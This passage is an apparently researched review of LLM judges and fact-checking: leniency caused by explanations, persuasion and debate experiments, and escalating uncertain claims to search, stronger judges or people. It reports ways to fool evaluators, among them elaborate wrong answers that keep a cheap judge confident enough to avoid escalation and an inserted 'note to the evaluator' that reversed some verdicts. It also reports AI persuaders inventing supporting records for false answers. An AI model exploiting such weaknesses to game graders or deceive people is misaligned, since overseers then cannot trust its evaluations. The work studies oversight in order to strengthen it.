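This kind of failure is easy to miss because the judges' overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. They accepted more wrong answers, but they also accepted more right ones, which nearly offset the errors. Gemma 3 27B even became more accurate overall while rejecting fewer wrong answers.

Explanations can inflate a model's score when a judge evaluates it. Suppose half of a model's answers are right. At the average rates, the judges would accept 67% of its answers without explanations and 79% with them, so the model would seem to have improved by 12 percentage points just by adding explanations. Training that rewards whatever the judge accepts could also teach the model to attach explanations without making its answers any better.

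Leniency should be easier to fix than poor discrimination, because a user can set a stricter threshold, for example by accepting only answers rated "definitely correct". But the right adjustment differs between judges, and finding it requires a sample of answers with known labels, in the same format and with the same sort of explanation as the answers to be judged. Cai and colleagues found that warning judges to be careful and having them solve the problem before judging both gave limited protection, which varied between models. Solving first had helped GPT-4 with mathematics in 2023, but a judge that misreads a chart is likely to misread it while solving the problem too.

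The 14 judges include recent models but not the strongest of late 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results give some reason to hope that the strongest would do better. But Gemini 3 Flash could answer 74% of the questions itself, more than any other judge, and explanations still made it more lenient. Cai and colleagues also report that persuasive arguments caused errors on a further 70 easy questions, including ones the judges answered correctly on their own.

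### A forceful falsehood against a calm truth

Unlike the image experiment, where only one side was argued, Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, gave judges one statement from each side. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. One AI agent received the correct answer and explained it neutrally. Another received a false answer and defended it forcefully, without expressing doubt. Neither could reply to the other. A third agent, the judge, picked the answer it thought correct and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. All three were copies of the same model. The study used five open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are now old.

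Agarwal and Khanna count how often the judge picks the false answer, and also weight each verdict by the judge's confidence. If *c* is the confidence of a verdict, the weighted rate is

(sum of *c* over wrong verdicts) / (sum of *c* over all verdicts).

Suppose a judge makes ten choices and gets three wrong. The plain error rate is 30%. If its confidence was 0.9 on the three wrong choices and 0.5 on the seven right ones, the weighted rate is 2.7/6.2, or 44%. If it was equally confident throughout, the weighted rate is also 30%. The weighted rate therefore exceeds the plain rate when a judge is more confident, on average, in its wrong choices than in its right ones. Agarwal and Khanna calculate *c* by multiplying the judge's stated confidence by the probability that the model assigns to its choice.

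All five models sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. They were usually less confident when wrong, but Phi-4, one of the two largest, stayed fairly confident even then. The weighted rate was lowest when each side had 90 to 120 words. Shorter answers may give the judge too little information, and longer ones may sway it with more rhetoric, but this is a guess.

We can't tell from this how much the forceful tone mattered. The two sides differed in tone, argument and answer, and the judges never chose between the two answers without arguments. One question asks for the full name of a Spanish football club, beginning with "Real", that has a white and black kit and helped found La Liga. The correct answer is Real Union, and the false side argued for Real Madrid. A small model might well choose Real Madrid with nobody arguing for it, just as Gemma 2 9B associated the B58 bus with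 BMW. Having the forceful agent sometimes defend the truth would have shown whether the tone persuaded the judges or they just didn't know the answer.

### How people respond to different kinds of question

Experiments with people have done more to separate the effect of the argument from that of the kind of question. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an online quiz in which 1,242 Americans took part as quiz takers or persuaders. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, at random. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders won cash bonuses.

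There were three kinds of question. Trivia questions were statements to judge true or false. In the second set, the wrong option was made up, such as a civilisation called "Shiamesh" as the alternative to the Incas. The third set asked for forecasts two weeks ahead, such as whether New York would be warmer than on the day of the question. Nobody knew these answers yet, so the "right" answer for the persuader was that the recent trend would continue, which it did for 14 of the 18 questions.

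Schoenegger and colleagues report how often persuaders succeeded on all questions and on the questions that weren't forecasts. About a third of the questions were forecasts, so we can estimate the success rates for forecasts alone from those results.

| Share of attempts that succeeded | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, arguing for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
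| All questions, arguing for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Trivia and invented options, for the right answer | 94.0% | 89.8% |
| Trivia and invented options, for the wrong answer | 40.0% | 28.2% |
| Forecasts, for the trend (implied) | about 78% | about 76% |
| Forecasts, against the trend (implied) | about 57% | about 50% |

Claude moved people about equally far on factual questions and forecasts, measured by how much their answers depended on which side it argued. On factual questions, people gave the right answer 94% of the time when Claude argued for it and 60% when Claude argued against it, a gap of 34 points. On forecasts, they sided with the trend about 78% of the time when Claude argued for it and 43% when Claude argued against it, a gap of about 35 points. Claude succeeded less often when arguing for a wrong fact (40%) than when arguing against the trend (about 57%) because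 more people started out knowing the factual answer. These success rates are a less fair measure of Claude's influence, since people who know nothing about a forecast will often go against the trend without any help.

The gaps for the human persuaders were about 18 points on facts and 26 on forecasts. Perhaps ordinary people find it harder to invent a convincing case against a known fact than to speculate about the weather.

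A follow-up study used DeepSeek V3 as the persuader and replaced the forecasts with claims about finance and conspiracy theories. On the trivia and invented options used in both studies, DeepSeek succeeded 91.9% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 34.7% when arguing for the wrong one.

Persuasion also made people more confident. Quiz takers who talked to Claude reported an average confidence of 78.9%, compared with 66.5% for those who worked alone, even though Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Claude's advantage over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question.

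### When the truth is more persuasive

If true claims are easier to argue for than false ones, a judge who listens to arguments should end up better informed on average. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) tested this in four experiments. People answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, who had to argue for an assigned answer and could say false things to support it. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another person in the fourth.

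An adviser's record can affect how persuasive it is, so the researchers looked at conversations in which that record was unrelated to whether the adviser's answer was true. When the AI adviser disagreed with participants in these conversations, it persuaded them 81% of the time with a true answer and 71% of the time with a false one.

Nearly all of this advantage came from people who had started out confident. The fitted advantage of truth was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Confident people with the right answer were harder to mislead, and the adviser's predicted success rate with them fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90%. Confident people with the wrong answer were nearly as easy to correct as unsure ones (77% against 83%). The researchers had not planned this analysis, but the pattern makes sense,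 because someone who knows nothing about a question has nothing to compare the argument with.

True answers had an advantage partly because the AI advisers sometimes gave up defending false ones. They abandoned their assigned answer in 8% of the conversations where it was false, but in only one of 1,467 where it was true. Almost half of these retreats concerned one puzzle, which asks when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day will be half the size it reaches on day 10. The answer is day 9, as anyone can check by doubling, but the adviser had to defend day 5. GPT-4.5 conceded in more than half of those conversations. Excluding all the retreats left the overall advantage of true answers just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053), though its link with confidence grew stronger. GPT-5 never gave in during 702 conversations, but these no longer included the sourdough puzzle.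 Advisers may give up less often as models become better at following instructions, which would reduce the advantage of true answers.

The third experiment compares a bare assertion with a sustained argument. Half of the participants saw only a message claiming that a particular answer was correct, and the rest had a conversation. On the last question, every participant started out very sure of the right answer. The bare message for the wrong answer succeeded 17% of the time, and the conversation succeeded 42% of the time. Conversation also gave people something to check, and on earlier questions, among people who got no feedback, it raised the success rate of true answers more than that of false ones. Bare messages succeeded 25% of the time when true and 32% when false, while conversations succeeded 81% and 48% of the time.

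People did not learn to distrust a bad adviser on their own. In the same experiment, an AI adviser that had argued for the wrong answer on the first four questions succeeded on the fifth 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had been right all four times. Chance could explain that difference. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the rates were 21% for the adviser that had been wrong and 67% for the one that had been right.

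### Does this carry over to AI judges?

Some evidence suggests that an AI judge's prior knowledge protects it in the same way. In the experiment with copied news reports, phi4 was much easier to persuade about invented people than about facts it could be expected to have learned in training. Judges also overrode a false answer key more often when the question involved a famous name. If so, a closed-book judge reading an argument about a village official would be in roughly the same position as the unsure participants in Jones and colleagues' study, and the truth would have no advantage.

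The image experiment is less reassuring, because explanations raised the acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. Judges often reversed verdicts of "definitely incorrect". Confident people also often changed their minds, though after a whole conversation rather than one paragraph. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, so AI judges aren't necessarily worse than people.

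An AI judge's stated confidence may also be a poor guide to how well supported its verdict is. People's confidence predicted how well they would resist a false argument, but an AI judge's confidence can't predict this as well if the judge answers "definitely" whether or not it has good grounds.

Researchers could test this without much difficulty. They could ask a closed-book judge for its confidence in a set of claims, then show it equally well-written arguments for and against each claim in separate sessions. They could then compare how often true and false arguments changed the verdict at each level of initial confidence and for each kind of claim. None of the persuasion experiments described here used this design.

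### Debate

Debate is meant to counter one-sided argument. Agarwal and Khanna recount that Irving and colleagues originally proposed having AI systems argue over several turns to bring out the truth. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate made people more accurate, while a single adviser did not.

The calculation for the image experiment suggests one reason why debate should help even when the arguments themselves are useless. An explanation mainly lowers the judge's bar for accepting an answer. If two rival answers both come with explanations and the judge must choose one, a lower bar no longer matters, because both answers benefit equally. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, a judge with discrimination *d′* picks the right one of two answers with probability

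Φ(*d′*/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At the average *d′* of 0.54 to 0.61, this comes to 65% to 67%. The same judges averaged 58% to 60% when they rated one answer at a time, counting right and wrong answers equally. Some of the improvement comes simply from seeing two answers when one of them must be right.

This only works if the two arguments are equally convincing. If the false argument is forceful and the true one is calm, as in Agarwal and Khanna's test, the judge may choose the false one because of how it is delivered. To do more than cancel out one-sided persuasion, a debate has to give the judge information it can use.

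*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that, on every task tested, judges gave better verdicts after two AIs debated opposing answers than after a single AI argued for a randomly assigned one. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped on reading questions where only the debaters could see the passage, but results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) also used stories that the judges couldn't read, but showed them which of the debaters' quotations came from the text. AI judges reached 76% accuracy and people 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without the debate. Both studies used models that are now old.

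Newer results are also mixed. In an experiment from October 2026, people corrected their judgments through debate, but weaker AI judges did not. In two other studies from 2026, debate helped weak judges reward or train stronger models.

Such differences probably depend on whether the judge can check what the debaters say. In a debate about the falling stone, one side can point out that the other has lost a factor of 2, and the judge can confirm this with a line of algebra, even though it may not have found the mistake by itself. The sourdough puzzle is similar. A judge too weak to follow the algebra gets little from such a debate, which might be why people benefit from some debates that don't help weaker models.

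In a debate about a minor footballer's birthplace, one side says Lima, the other says Quito, and each can claim to have read it somewhere. Asking for details doesn't help if the debater can make those up too. In the quiz experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to argue that Luther was Martin Luther's first name. When the quiz taker asked which documents showed this, it described monastery records and early letters. An honest opponent could say that the records don't support the claim, but the judge would still have only one assertion against another.

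The marked quotations in Khan and colleagues' experiment solved this problem by giving the judge a few lines it could rely on as genuine, so it could read a short passage instead of recalling a fact. Debate can't provide anything comparable when no such passage exists, as with a person who has no written record. With predictions, the debaters can quote past trends and base rates that the judge can check, but the outcome is still unknown.

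## Sending uncertain claims to search, a stronger judge or a person

When a judge can't settle a claim from memory and the arguments contain nothing it can check, it can pass the claim to a search tool, a stronger judge or a person. Researchers call this escalation. Escalating every claim would lose the speed and low cost of AI judges, so a system has to pick out the claims that need it. Most systems rely on the judge's confidence, which works only if the judge is less confident when it is wrong.

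### One threshold before the search and another after it

Badshah and colleagues built a system of this kind for answers to factual questions. The judge first decides from memory whether an answer is true or false. The researchers calculate its uncertainty from *p*, the probability that the model gives to the word "True" rather than "False":

*U* = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

This is 0 when the model is certain either way, and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when *p* is 0.5. If the uncertainty is low enough to meet a threshold, the system keeps the verdict. Otherwise it searches the web for the question, shows the judge the top three results and asks again. If the new verdict meets a separate threshold for verdicts made after a search, the system keeps that one. If not, it abstains and marks the claim for human review. (In the experiment, nobody reviewed these claims.)

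The user sets a limit on the share of kept verdicts that may be wrong. The system then tries out thresholds on a sample of claims with known answers, looking for the pair that keeps the most verdicts within the limit. A low error rate in a sample can be luck, so the system uses a cautious estimate called the Clopper–Pearson bound. Suppose the sample contains *m* kept verdicts, of which *w* are wrong. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which *w* or fewer errors would turn up only 5% of the time. If there are no errors, the bound *R* satisfies (1 − *R*)^*m* = 0.05, so

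*R* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*).

With 59 kept verdicts and no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 4.95%, just low enough to support a limit of 5%. With 58, it is 5.03%. A limit of 20% requires only 14 verdicts with no errors, or 100 verdicts with at most 13 errors.

The table shows coverage, the share of claims on which the system gives a verdict, at a limit of 20%. The judge, a small open-weight model called Qwen3-8B, judged its own answers and those of the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

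| Questions (coverage without search → with search) | Qwen3-8B's answers | Llama 3.1 70B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| General trivia (TriviaQA) | 59% → 100% | 82% → 99% |
| Subjects of mixed popularity (PopQA) | 3% → 100% | 8% → 48% |
| Questions typed into Google (NQ-Open) | 7% → 82% | 22% → 47% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 5% → 74% | 27% → 47% |

The jump from 3% to 100% on PopQA overstates how much search helped. From memory, Qwen3-8B judged only 44% of its own PopQA answers correctly, which is worse than guessing, presumably because it accepted many of its mistakes. With search it judged 88% correctly, and since the remaining 12% is below the 20% error limit, it could keep every verdict. At a 5% limit, the same system kept no PopQA verdicts and only 12% of those on TriviaQA.

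Search helped less with the stronger model's answers. On PopQA, the judge assessed 77% of Llama's answers correctly after searching, so it had to abstain on many of them to stay within the limit. A stronger model's mistakes are probably more plausible and harder to catch. Search also made the judge less certain about 14% (PopQA) to 29% (HotpotQA) of its own model's answers. Badshah and colleagues attribute this to conflicting or only partly relevant search results. The threshold for verdicts after a search lets the system abstain on these claims.

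Some of the gain appeared even without evidence. When the researchers ran the search version of the prompt without any search results, coverage of Qwen3-8B's answers was 83% on TriviaQA and 57% on HotpotQA. Search raised HotpotQA coverage from 5% to 74%, so about three quarters of that improvement appeared without evidence. (The paper's text puts the best result without evidence at 7%, which contradicts its table.) The new wording may have changed how readily the judge rejected an answer, but the experiment doesn't show why it helped.

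### What the error bound does and doesn't promise

The Clopper–Pearson bound applies to thresholds chosen in advance. The system instead tries every pair of thresholds in its sample, up to a million, and keeps the best, which may have a low error rate partly by chance. When Badshah and colleagues corrected for this, coverage at the 20% limit fell from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, but stayed at 100% on PopQA. They argue that the correction is much too severe because neighbouring thresholds keep nearly the same verdicts. Their results support this, since the average error over 100 random splits stayed within the limit without the correction. A user who wants a firmer guarantee could choose thresholds on one labelled sample and then apply the bound to a fresh one.

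The bound also limits only the overall rate of wrong verdicts, not the share of false claims the judge accepts. If nine claims in ten are true, a judge that accepts everything is wrong 10% of the time, which meets a 20% limit. Someone worried about confident falsehoods needs to apply a separate bound to the false claims in the sample.

Both calculations depend on correct labels. In this experiment, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether each answer matched the answer key. Counting only exact matches as correct reduced coverage for a Qwen3-14B judge on NQ-Open from 56% to zero at a limit of 15%. Exact matching is too strict for this purpose, but the drop shows that coverage can depend heavily on how answers are labelled.

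Labels can also be out of date, as one of their examples shows. The question is which North African country has a plain green flag. Qwen3-14B accepted the answer "Chad" from memory, describing Chad's flag as a solid green rectangle. After searching, it rejected Chad because the results pointed to Libya. Libya is also the answer in the key, but it replaced its green flag in 2011.

A system that escalates only uncertain verdicts can't catch confident mistakes. For example, the same judge accepted Steve Carell as the voice of a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants* and called this a well-documented fact. A search showed that the actor was Johnny Depp. If the judge's internal confidence was as high as its wording suggests, such a system would have kept the wrong verdict without searching.

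A better measure of uncertainty can help. Badshah and colleagues trained an add-on to predict from the judge's internal activations whether each verdict was correct. At a limit of 5%, the add-on raised coverage on PopQA from zero to 71%. Training it requires labelled claims and access to the judge's internals, which users of most commercial judges don't have.

### A cheap judge backed by an expensive one

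Li and colleagues tested escalation to a stronger judge in September 2026. Their first judge was JEV, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that gives a probability for each allowed verdict and writes no text. The stronger judge was GPT-6 Astra, set to low reasoning effort. JEV costs about 4 cents per 1,000 verdicts, and GPT-6 Astra costs about $12. In most tests, the judges chose the better of two responses.

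| What the judge had to assess | JEV | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| Quality of chat responses | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Whether supplied evidence supports an answer | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Expert knowledge | 83.9% | 90.9% |
| Computer code | 78.8% | 91.7% |
| Mathematics | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| Logic puzzles | 68.4% | 95.9% |

In the first three rows, the judges could reach a verdict from the text alone. JEV fell behind GPT-6 Astra when the task required specialised knowledge, and further behind when it required reasoning through a problem. The difference appeared even within coding. Both judges were right at least 99% of the time on pairs where the bug was visible in the code. On harder programming problems, where the judge had to trace what the code would do, JEV scored 76% and GPT-6 Astra 98%.

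On JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs with one objectively correct answer in each, GPT-6 Astra scored 93.1% and JEV 78.6%. The judges had no answer key, so this is strong evidence that a current model can check difficult answers closed-book. The scores don't measure how often a judge accepts a wrong answer, though, because the judges knew that one answer in each pair was right.

Elaborate wrong answers misled JEV more than they misled GPT-6 Astra. RM-Bench presents each right and wrong answer in three styles, from concise to detailed. JEV was right 85.4% of the time when the two answers had the same style, but only 76.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. Among the verdicts JEV gave with at least 90% confidence, 3.0% were wrong when the styles matched and 7.9% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. An elaborate falsehood can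 therefore mislead a cheap judge and leave its confidence too high for the claim to be escalated.

In the main routing test, Li and colleagues kept JEV's verdict when its confidence was at least 90% and used GPT-6 Astra's otherwise. They chose this threshold before seeing the test results. They then ran a live test on new pairs where JEV was weak, with thresholds of 95% and 99%.

| Test | Escalated | JEV alone | JEV with escalation | GPT-6 Astra alone | Cost relative to GPT-6 Astra alone |
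|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (mostly ordinary preferences) | 25% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench | 65% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| Live test on new correctness pairs | 74% | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 76% |

Escalation nearly matched or slightly beat GPT-6 Astra's accuracy in every row, but it saved little money where the cheap judge was weak. It also can't correct mistakes that both judges make. JEV was wrong on 75 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs, and GPT-6 Astra was wrong on 15 of those too.

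### Other ways to get a stronger verdict

A stronger judge doesn't have to be a larger model. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that can write out its reasoning, on JudgeBench. The model scored 65.6% without reasoning and 84.0% with it, though with reasoning each verdict took about two minutes on a laptop. A model of the same size that gives only a decision scored at most 68.3% without an answer key, so the small models' weakness on hard questions came mostly from not reasoning.

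Subramanian also had GPT-5.6 write a short answer to each question and asked the cheap judges whether the answers they were grading agreed with it. On JudgeBench, this raised the score of a newer version of JEV from 82.3% to 91.4%, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 94.7%. The method is cheapest when many answers share a question. Grading sixteen answers to one question cost about half a cent with JEV and a shared reference answer, compared with 8 cents for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. But if the reference answer is wrong, all sixteen verdicts may be wrong too, because judges often follow a false answer key.

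Escalating uncertain verdicts to Claude Opus 5.5 produced a pattern similar to the one in the JEV study. On a test of whether responses followed instructions, escalating 17% of items was enough to match Opus's accuracy. On JudgeBench, accuracy was still about two points below Opus's after escalating 60% of items.

The cheap first judge can also be easier to manipulate than a stronger one. Subramanian inserted a note to the evaluator in the wrong answer of each pair. This reversed 23% of the newer JEV's correct verdicts and 49% of another model's, but none of the best model's. Anyone who routes claims written by strangers should test for this, because a successful note might make the first judge so confident that the claim isn't escalated.

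### High confidence without a source

The part of the JEV study closest to ordinary closed-book fact-checking gave much worse results. Li and colleagues took 200 responses of 20 to 400 words from HaluEval, a 2023 collection of AI-written text with labels for false or invented statements. Half of the responses were labeled as containing such a statement. The judges saw the user's question and the response, but no source.

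| Judge | Agreement with the labels | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 53.5% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.0% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 96% |

None of these results is clearly better than the 50% that guessing would give. Confidence was also about as good as guessing at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, with a ROC-AUC between 48% and 51%, so no confidence threshold could have separated them.

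Labeling errors may partly explain this result. Li and colleagues didn't check the labels on these 200 responses, but they checked some in another part of HaluEval, where the judges had evidence. Of 26 answers on which both JEV and GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the label, a human reviewer sided with the judges on 24. Those labels came from a different process, so the share of errors may differ here.

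We can estimate how much bad labels could explain. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and the judge's own errors are unrelated to the labelling errors, then a judge that agrees with a share *A* of the labels is really right on

(*A* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

of the responses. For GPT-5.4's 56%, this gives 60% if a fifth of the labels are wrong and 65% if three tenths are. The labels would have to be very bad for GPT-5.4 to be a good judge of these responses. Its task was also harder than judging one claim, because a single false statement makes the whole response count as false.

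Li and colleagues did not run GPT-6 Astra on these responses. It might do considerably better, since it was far ahead on expert knowledge and reasoning. But high confidence alone would not show that its judgments were better, because GPT-5.4 was the most confident of the three and still close to guessing.

### Why each kind of claim needs its own check

A system can meet its error limit on average and still do badly on one kind of claim. Suppose it keeps the judge's verdicts on 900 well-known facts, of which 2% are wrong, and on 100 obscure facts, of which 30% are wrong. That makes 18 + 30 = 48 errors in 1,000 verdicts, or 4.8%, which meets a 5% limit. If obscure facts later make up half of the verdicts it keeps, the overall error rate rises to 16% without any change in the judge.

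In the JEV study, easy pairs in the sample used to choose escalation thresholds hid a loss of accuracy on harder pairs. Li and colleagues chose the thresholds on 64 RewardBench pairs and 32 JudgeBench pairs, allowing escalation to lose at most two points of accuracy compared with using the stronger judge alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the chosen threshold gained 0.8 points on new RewardBench pairs but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench. With gpt-oss-120b instead of JEV as the first judge and GPT-6 Astra as the stronger one, the loss on JudgeBench was 7.4 points.

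They reduced this risk by choosing thresholds more cautiously. For each labelled pair, let *d* be 1 if only the system with escalation is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. If *s* is the standard deviation of *d* over *n* pairs, the cautious rule accepts a threshold only when

average *d* − 1.645 *s*/√*n* ≥ −0.02.

In one sample of 100 pairs, for example, a confidence threshold of 90% lost exactly two points. The lower bound was a loss of 4.3 points, so the cautious rule selected 95%, which had lost nothing. In simulations, a rule based only on the average loss selected a threshold that lost more than two points on new pairs between 40% and 50% of the time. The cautious rule did so about 5% of the time with 96 labelled pairs, and using separate thresholds for the two benchmarks cut this to 0.6%.

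Setting a separate error limit for each kind of claim requires more labels. Supporting a 5% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 59 kept verdicts of each kind, with no errors among them. With five kinds of claim, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 25%. Cutting the risk to 1% for each kind raises the minimum to 90 correct verdicts per kind, or 450 in total, and more are needed if the judge makes some errors.

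Averages can also mislead when a judge chooses between answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores for four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation was 0.47 over all the answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because GPT-5 had mostly recognised which prompts tended to get good answers. When GPT-5 picked the best of the four, its choices gave only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given over a random choice. Landesberg didn't compare kinds of claim, but the same remedy applies, which is to measure the judge on the decision it has to make.

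### What search can't fix

Search helps when a judge lacks a fact, but some judges still fail when given the right page. In November 2026, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* compared ten open-weight models, with 9 to 122 billion parameters, on 293 claims. Every judge saw the same evidence for each claim, so differences between them could not come from the search.

Human annotators marked 215 of the claims as supported or refuted. Each judge ended up with "not enough information" on 17 to 82 of these. A larger model didn't reliably help. The 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen abstained on 17, and the 122-billion-parameter version abstained on 28. On the 100 real-world claims in the set, accuracy ranged from 48% to 72%, and only two of the ten judges beat the 66% that always answering "refuted" would score.

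Some of those abstentions may have been reasonable, because the researchers hadn't checked whether the shared evidence was enough to settle each claim. In a separate test where they did check, the 9-billion-parameter model received the complete evidence for 226 claims and still gave the wrong verdict on 56, about a quarter.

One of those claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The evidence stated that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge's written reasoning was that the claim was false, but its final verdict was "supported". A program that checked verdicts against the reasoning detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information". More searching could not have helped, since the judge had already found the right sentence and interpreted it correctly. Eight of the ten judges in the comparison contradicted their own reasoning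 in this way.

Other mistakes came from a stricter standard of proof. The judge wouldn't reject a claim shown to have started on a satirical website, because the evidence didn't directly address the event. It also wouldn't take some simple steps, such as dividing two numbers to check a percentage. A calculator or a clearer instruction might fix the division, but how much weight to give a claim's satirical origin is a policy question.

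Safety checks can add errors. The program that checked this judge's verdicts changed 24 of them to "not enough information". Ten of the original verdicts had been right, and five of the changes corrected a mistake. One rule required extra proof for claims about what somebody had said. The program applied it to the claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb.

A wider search can also lead a judge to rule on claims it should leave undecided. The researchers replaced collections of about 50 relevant passages with nearly 21 million passages from Wikipedia. The judge was about as accurate as before on the Wikipedia-based claims that had enough evidence. But of the 65 claims that annotators had marked as lacking enough information, it correctly abstained on 14, down from 49. The search found pages on the right subject, and the judge usually treated them as proof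 for or against the claim. Letting the model plan further searches produced no clear improvement. Some of the annotators' labels could be wrong, however, if the larger collection contained evidence they had missed.

These results fit the large gains on PopQA. A question about who wrote a novel needs one name, which a search result can supply. Many real-world claims also require the judge to interpret what it finds. Curated fact-checks of political claims helped judges so much partly because they already included that interpretation.

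### What a person adds and costs

A person can ask what a vague claim means, contact a source or notice that an answer key is out of date, but people are far slower than AI judges. The experts who marked olympiad mathematics for *Hard2Verify* needed about two and a half hours per solution. Most factual claims take less time to check, but the ones escalated to people are the hardest to settle.

The amount of human work depends heavily on the error limit. At a limit of 20%, the system that Badshah and colleagues built would send people about 180 of every 1,000 Qwen3-8B answers to NQ-Open questions. At 15 minutes each, that is 45 hours. At a limit of 10%, it would send about 980, or 245 hours, so the AI judge would save almost no work.

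Whether a review is worthwhile depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *q* be the judge's confidence, *e* the reviewer's error rate, *L* the cost of a wrong verdict and *c* the cost of a review. A review is worth its cost when

(1 − *q* − *e*)*L* > *c*.

Suppose a review costs $12.50, a wrong verdict costs $200 and reviewers are wrong 5% of the time. A person should review any verdict with confidence below about 89%. If a wrong verdict costs only $20, a review is never worthwhile, because confidence would have to be below 33% and a judge choosing between two verdicts is always at least 50% sure. A verdict from GPT-6 Astra costs about a cent, so asking it first makes sense for almost any claim that matters. The formula assumes that confidence is well calibrated, which it clearly wasn't for the unsourced responses from HaluEval.

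Human verdicts are also less certain than a single label suggests. Li and colleagues had a member of their team review 183 items without seeing the original labels or the judges' verdicts. Most were items on which JEV or GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the label. After further review, 36 still had no clear answer because both responses were acceptable, neither was, or the reviewers couldn't tell. A second person was supposed to review every item independently, but Claude Fable 5.1 did this instead, so the study doesn't show how often two people would agree. Professional fact-checkers often disagreed on the posts used to test Grok.

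When qualified reviewers disagree after seeing the same evidence, the disagreement is worth reporting. A majority vote would hide it, as happened when a panel of AI judges outvoted the one member that had found conflicting evidence. Reviewers should record their own verdict before they see the judge's explanation, since a plausible explanation can mislead people too. They also need access to sources, because without them they are relying on memory, as a closed-book AI judge does. On obscure subjects, those sources may not exist.

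### Matching claims to checks

A judge can be confidently wrong, so some claims should go to a search or a calculation however sure the judge is. This requires sorting claims by kind before judging them. Predictions and events dated after the training cutoff are easy to sort, but other claims need to be split first. For example, "Unemployment fell to 3.5% because of the tax cut" contains a figure that a search can check and a causal claim that economists may dispute.

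No study has tested a complete routing scheme like this. The table is an inference from separate experiments, so anyone who uses it should check the error rates on their own claims.

| Kind of claim | Where to send it first | What to do if doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known, stable facts | Recall, with a confidence threshold tested on similar claims | Search |
| Obscure facts about people, places and works | Search, even if the judge is confident | Answer "not verified" rather than "false"; send important claims to someone with access to specialist records |
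| Calculated physics answers | Calculation, by a judge that solves the problem before seeing the answer, or by running code | Ask an expert to check the assumptions and the meaning of the question |
| News claims and statistics | Search for the original source, checking the figure, date, population and comparison | Ask a fact-checker whether a technically correct claim is misleading |
| Events after the training cutoff | Search, with the date of the evidence in the verdict | Wait for better reports, or abstain |
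| Science that only the public disputes | Recall for the main finding; search for details such as dose or population | Expert review |
| Science on which the evidence conflicts | Search for reviews of the evidence on both sides | Expert review, with "conflicting" as a possible verdict |
| Predictions | A probability, using search for recent news and past frequencies | Keep the probability, and score it after the outcome |
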